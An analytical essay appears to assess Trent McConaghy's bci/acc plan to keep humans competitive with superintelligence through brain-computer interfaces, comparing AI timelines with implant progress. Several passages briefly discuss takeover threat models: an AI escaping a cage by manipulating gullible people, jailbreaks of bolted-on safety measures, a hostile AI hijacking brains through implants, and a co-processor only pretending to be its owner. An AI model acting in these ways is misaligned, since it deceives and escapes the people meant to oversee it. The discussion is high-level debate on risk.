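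Rutt also expected a fast takeoff, because he thinks humans barely qualify as generally intelligent. People can hold only about seven things in mind, and they alter their memories every time they recall them. A machine with an accurate memory and room for a whole book in its working memory would be far ahead of humans without any new theory of intelligence. This argument is a useful addition to McConaghy's because it doesn't depend on growth in hardware.

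Goertzel argued that if the passage from AGI to superintelligence takes weeks, the first AGI becomes the first superintelligence, because nobody else has time to catch up. If it takes two years, he said, other AGIs will appear, some quite unlike human minds, and superintelligence will come out of their competition or cooperation. McConaghy's range mostly implies the second scenario.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

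By late 2026 the evidence on this was mixed. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That measures how much the researchers rely on AI, but not how much more they discover. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is more direct evidence.

By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October account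 deserves more weight because it included measurements and a company has little to gain from playing down its own acceleration.

If AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its work much, writing code was not the main bottleneck. Part of the explanation may be the need for human steering, which AGI as McConaghy defines it would remove, so Goertzel's estimate of months is still possible. But an AGI would also have to test its ideas by training new models, using chips it would have to share with everyone else who wants them.

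## Do his dates justify the urgency of bci/acc?

McConaghy's answer to fast-improving machines is to connect people to the same silicon. He made the case for this in the February 2024 interview, in six steps:

1. Superintelligence is near, three to ten years away.
2. It may not respect human rights.
3. Nobody can slow its development, because one country or company that carried on would dominate the rest.
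4. People therefore need a substrate that can compete with silicon.
5. Uploading, which means moving a mind onto a computer, would provide one but is too far off.
6. So engineers must speed up brain-computer interfaces and get them to millions of people, or better, billions.

If ASI is as close as McConaghy predicts, people need interfaces urgently, but engineers have less time to build them. He seems well aware of this, since he called the contest a horse race in which "our horse is losing", according to The Jim Rutt Show's transcript.

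He first published the idea in 2016 without drawing much attention to it, because he worried it sounded wild. He has since presented it to a group at NASA that studies existential risk, according to the episode notes for Wilser's podcast interview *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*.

### Why he thinks nobody can slow AI down

McConaghy writes in his slides that there are "no actual brakes" on AI development. He sees a race between the United States and China, with too much at stake for either to let the other get ahead. He compares it to nuclear weapons, which still exist after decades of disarmament talks. Rutt added that nothing happened after prominent people signed a letter calling for a slowdown. McConaghy also expects governments to use safety as an excuse for surveillance while development continues inside groups they control. He says a pause would allow more time to work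 on the problem but wouldn't solve it.

The nuclear comparison is less discouraging than McConaghy suggests. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since the 1980s. One defector would ruin a permanent ban on superintelligence, but a delay of several years only requires holding back the developers who are close to building it. The industry's dependence on TSMC, which McConaghy describes in his account of the chip shortage, is also a possible way to slow AI development. Governments may never agree to use it, but bci/acc faces political obstacles too.

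He quickly rejects several other ideas. He says caging an AI would fail because people are gullible, and recalls how the hacker Kevin Mitnick got into computer systems by phoning offices with a story about a pregnant wife. He says adding safety measures to a finished AI leads to "endless jailbreaks". He uses a clown emoji in his slides to dismiss the proposal that an AGI should solve the problem. He is more favorable to aligning an AI (making it want what people want) while it grows. His answer in the slides to whether anyone could align something a thousand times smarter than a person is "Start with 1x." The co-processor in his own plan follows the same principle.

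### A branch of effective accelerationism

The name bci/acc is a play on e/acc (effective accelerationism), a movement of technology optimists who want to speed up development. e/acc supporters would give everyone access to powerful AI, so that millions of AIs keep one another in check. McConaghy likes this idea and compares it to the separation of powers in the American constitution. He calls bci/acc a "zoom in" on one part of e/acc, much as Vitalik Buterin's d/acc concentrates on decentralised and defensive technology.

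But his slides also list e/acc among the answers that fall short, because it "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking". A million superintelligent AIs might balance one another and still leave people with no say. With bci/acc, he keeps e/acc's optimism and belief in markets but tries to give humans a place among the competitors.

### From headset to co-processor

McConaghy names three hurdles: engineering, regulatory approval and public acceptance. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is addressing them in that order, starting with patients. The other route starts with non-surgical devices that healthy people want to buy. These might read electrical signals through the scalp (EEG), track the eyes, or use near-infrared light to follow blood flow near the surface of the brain.

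He suggests several uses that might make such devices popular. A wearer could send a text message by thinking it and read the reply on a pair of glasses, or silently question a language model. Smart glasses could record what the wearer sees and let them search it later. Two people might communicate in pictures, with an AI drawing what each imagines. Users would then want more bandwidth, and eventually only implants or optogenetics (genetically altering neurons so that light can control them) could supply it.

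Rutt thought some of this was "hand wavy". He had owned Google Glass, found no use for it and eventually gave it away for a museum. He said a headset would have to be about five times better than taking out a phone, and McConaghy agreed that it needed to be five or ten times better at something. McConaghy didn't know which use would succeed and hoped that dozens of companies would try.

His own history should have made him more doubtful. He had been buying consumer devices since the 1990s, and the signal was never good enough to build a company on. He also wrongly said that Stephen Hawking typed his books by EEG, as proof that the technology had existed for decades. Hawking used a hand switch and later a sensor that detected his cheek movements.

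Once people have high-bandwidth interfaces, McConaghy expects each of them to add a silicon co-processor. It would start with about a tenth of the brain's power, then grow to half, to equal power, and eventually to a thousand times as much. The brain would correct it continuously, as human raters correct a language model in training, so that it stayed aligned with its owner and felt like part of them. He says little about the mechanism. *Research direction: be the AGI you want to see in the world*, a parallel proposal whose authors say they are not neuroscientists, is more specific. It proposes connecting electrodes to an artificial neural network and training the network to predict and write the brain's activity.

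This path ends with a 90-year-old (94 in Wilser's notes) on their deathbed, whose silicon side is a thousand times more powerful than their brain. They clip off the biological part "like a fingernail" and carry on. Someone who is 40 now will turn 90 in 2076, more than forty years after McConaghy's latest date for ASI. People could compete with ASI before that stage, but only with a co-processor of comparable power.

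Such a co-processor would not fit in anyone's head. Running a tenth of a brain on the rack that Hotz used to define a person of compute would draw about three kilowatts, as much as an electric kettle, and running a thousand brains would draw about 30 megawatts. Chips will become more efficient, but for a long time most of this extended mind would sit in a data centre. McConaghy, whose slogan is "Not your keys, not your thoughts", wants it to run on decentralised networks under its owner's control.

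### Brain interfaces in 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 recipients two years later, and by November 2026 Neuralink had more than 30.

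That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, its first pivotal trial, the kind that produces the main evidence for approval. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational. Other companies are at a similar point. Alexander describes the most advanced developers in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* as moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials.

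Brain implants already help some patients communicate. One man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, has used an implant from the University of California, Davis for two years without researchers present. He speaks through it with 99% accuracy and works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). Two other paralysed people typed at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

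Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second. The user selects targets on a grid, and the score rises with speed and accuracy. Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and 8.0 by May 2024. The company announced a score of 11.32 in October 2026, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*).

Those few scores are thin evidence for a trend, but they suggest that performance doubles every two years counting from Arbaugh's first session, or about every five counting from May 2024. The computing power of AI chips sold doubles every nine months. In his slides, McConaghy calls for a hundred or a thousand times more bandwidth. At the rates of improvement so far, even a hundredfold rise would take roughly 14 to 32 years. This fits poorly with his "silicon Midas touch", since an implant puts silicon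 directly into the brain, yet the connection has improved much more slowly than the chips.

The implant maker Paradromics (2026) has recorded over 200 bits per second in sheep. Its device read responses to sounds from the part of the brain that handles hearing, so the figure measures how much the hardware can pick up, not how much an animal or a person can deliberately send. Paradromics announced that its first human participant used the implant in September 2026 to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone.

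Devices outside the skull are further behind. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI and brain implants, notes that these devices have lower bandwidth. Researchers have reconstructed the gist of heard or imagined language without surgery, but they used fMRI, which requires a large hospital scanner. Near-infrared devices are more portable but, like fMRI, they track blood flow, which peaks about five seconds after neurons fire. McConaghy imagined people refining a mental picture faster than that, within half a second to three seconds.

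The closest thing to his popular headset may be the wristband that Meta has sold with its display glasses since September 2025. It reads electrical signals from the muscles, so wearers can control the glasses with tiny finger movements. The wristband supports his belief that people will buy new ways to control computers, but weakens his expectation that demand will lead them to implants, because few people will want an operation if a wristband is good enough.

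### Four arrival dates

Neuralink plans to follow LINK participants for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If surgeons finish operating by the end of 2027, the last results will come by the end of 2029. Regulators might accept earlier data, but they would still be judging a device for people with severe paralysis, who have far more to gain from brain surgery than healthy customers do.

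The table compares this timetable with possible dates for ASI. The entries after 2027 are rough guesses that assume the trials go well.

| ASI arrives | Where implants might be | What bci/acc could offer by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | LINK under way, perhaps a hundred or so recipients | Nothing that helps against ASI |
| 2030 | A first approval for severe paralysis | Cursor control and speech for patients |
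| 2034 | Several medical uses, perhaps a few healthy volunteers | Early experiments with co-processors |
| 2045 or later | Routine surgery, possibly millions of users | A fair test of the plan |

McConaghy's ranges end by early 2034, so on his dates the plan almost certainly comes too late. Between January and November 2026, the number of Neuralink recipients grew at about 50% a year. At that rate, it would reach a million around 2050. The number of trial places limits how many people can get an implant, and commercial sales could grow much faster. But even if the number of recipients rose tenfold every year from now on, it would not reach a million until mid-2031.

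He blames part of the delay on regulators. In his slides he accuses them of "bike-shedding", after the story of a committee that approves a nuclear reactor quickly and then argues for hours about a bicycle shed. He suggests that regulators give 95% of their attention to whether a device is safe for a particular ailment and 5% to the risk to everyone. He expects Western governments to relent because of that risk, or smaller countries to allow implants first. Faster approval could save years, but someone would still have to work out how to build the co-processor. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* predicts that by 2035 a medical implant might run its decoding software on the device itself, which would be useful but still very far from a second brain.

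The LessWrong essay *We have to Upgrade* makes nearly the same argument as McConaghy. Its author estimates that humans will lose control of AI in about six years but won't be able to upgrade themselves for about fifteen, and concludes that they will lose this race on the current path. One commenter, who had begun a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement, thought substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. The commenter also judged that the same effort would delay the loss of control more than it would speed up the upgrade.

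McConaghy could reply that even a small chance is worth pursuing when all of humanity is at stake. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it is an equally good reason to try to slow AI down. He dismisses a slowdown, even though the extra years would help bci/acc more than they would help most plans, and would improve its chances more than anything else.

### Is bandwidth the bottleneck?

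McConaghy wants more bandwidth because he thinks much faster than he can speak. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people's senses take in about a billion bits per second, while their behaviour puts out only about ten. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* cites both figures to dispute their implications for implants. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second, and English text carries roughly one bit per letter, which gives about ten bits per second.

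If people also think at about that speed, a faster connection will carry little more information. Neuralink's 11.32 bits per second is already close to that, which would mean the implant has restored to a paralysed person roughly what others can do with their hands. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* made the same point without numbers, arguing that the limit is how fast humans think, not how fast they communicate.

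Paradromics sells high-bandwidth implants, so it has an interest in the opposite view. But in its comparison of implants, it correctly points out that two devices can have similar speeds in words per minute even though one responds much later than the other. Recording more neurons can make an implant quicker and more accurate, but it doesn't give the user more to express.

McConaghy's best defence is his idea of talking in pictures. The ten-bit figure measures behaviour, and a person describing a face in words may have far more detail in mind than they convey. A device that read the image directly could convey more of that detail. Present implants can't do this, because the best of them read the motor cortex and intercept commands on their way to the muscles. Rutt suspected that a language of pictures would need electrodes deep in the visual system, able to send and receive an image every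 25 milliseconds.

Screens already carry information very well in the other direction, from computer to brain, according to *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Loading a skill or an experience would mean writing it in the brain's format, which scientists are far from understanding. The site supports enhancing people, partly because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger, but calls it "not a competitive path". It compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T.

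### Would the co-processor be on our side?

Rutt raised a similar worry in the interview. An AI tied to a human brain has to work at a pace the brain can follow, but an independent AI doesn't. He said people might tame the slower kind, which he compared to a skateboard, and do nothing about the faster kind, which he compared to a Lamborghini.

McConaghy replied that humans start with nearly all the money and resources, so people with co-processors could stay ahead while the first AGIs were still poor. He admitted that this was "a big open question". His argument is also hard to reconcile with his AI DAO essays, in which AI programs soon earn and hold their own money. The head start would last longest if ASI followed AGI slowly, but he expects the gap to be one to three years.

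Rutt also asked whether a hostile ASI would hack people through a brain interface. A machine that could stimulate neurons directly might make someone do anything, whereas words and images can only persuade. McConaghy answered that the co-processor would be part of you and that being hacked by yourself makes no sense, though he conceded that it might only pretend to be you.

If the co-processor really has stayed aligned, his answer addresses the risk that it turns against its owner, but not the risk that an outside AI breaks in. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns of "brainjacking", in which an attacker uses an implant's wireless link or software updates to steal brain data or change the stimulation. A co-processor in a data centre would give attackers more ways in.

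It is also unclear whether the upgraded human would still be the one competing. Once the silicon side is a thousand times more powerful than the brain, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total. Another commenter on *We have to Upgrade* expected human-AI combinations to keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, after which they would be basically AI systems. McConaghy accepts much of this and hopes that what remains will still feel like the same person. He notes that the silicon side will certainly claim to be that person, whether or not it is.

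### The chess precedent

Rutt offered him a more hopeful comparison. He said that for about 18 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of a human and a computer could beat any chess computer playing alone. Perhaps people working with AI would have a similar period when they could compete with ASI.

Deep Blue won its match in 1997, so Rutt's 18 years would end in 2015, which is generous. For several years after the match, the best players could still draw matches against the leading commercial programs, as Kasparov did twice in 2003, so it is no surprise that a strong player with a computer did better than the computer alone. Tournaments open to both teams and unaided programs date from 2005 and were held only occasionally. Their results can therefore support about ten of the 18 years, and they don't establish the year when the human stopped helping.

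Rutt himself warned that at computer speed the period might be 1.8 years. If AGI arrived between late 2027 and late 2030, as McConaghy forecast, the contest would then end between 2029 and 2032, still too early for his implants. If the period lasted the full 18 years, the contest would end in the mid-2040s, when the plan might have a chance.

McConaghy liked the comparison and added one from his own career. His first company's software designed circuits by itself, but many of the designs were useless because the software didn't account for constraints that engineers took for granted. It worked much better once engineers guided it. Today, he said, ten or twenty engineers with such tools can design a chip with 20 billion transistors in three months. But those engineers, like the chess players, used a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. If people and AI together can outdo AI alone for a time, better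 software for working together could help them do so years before implants are ready.
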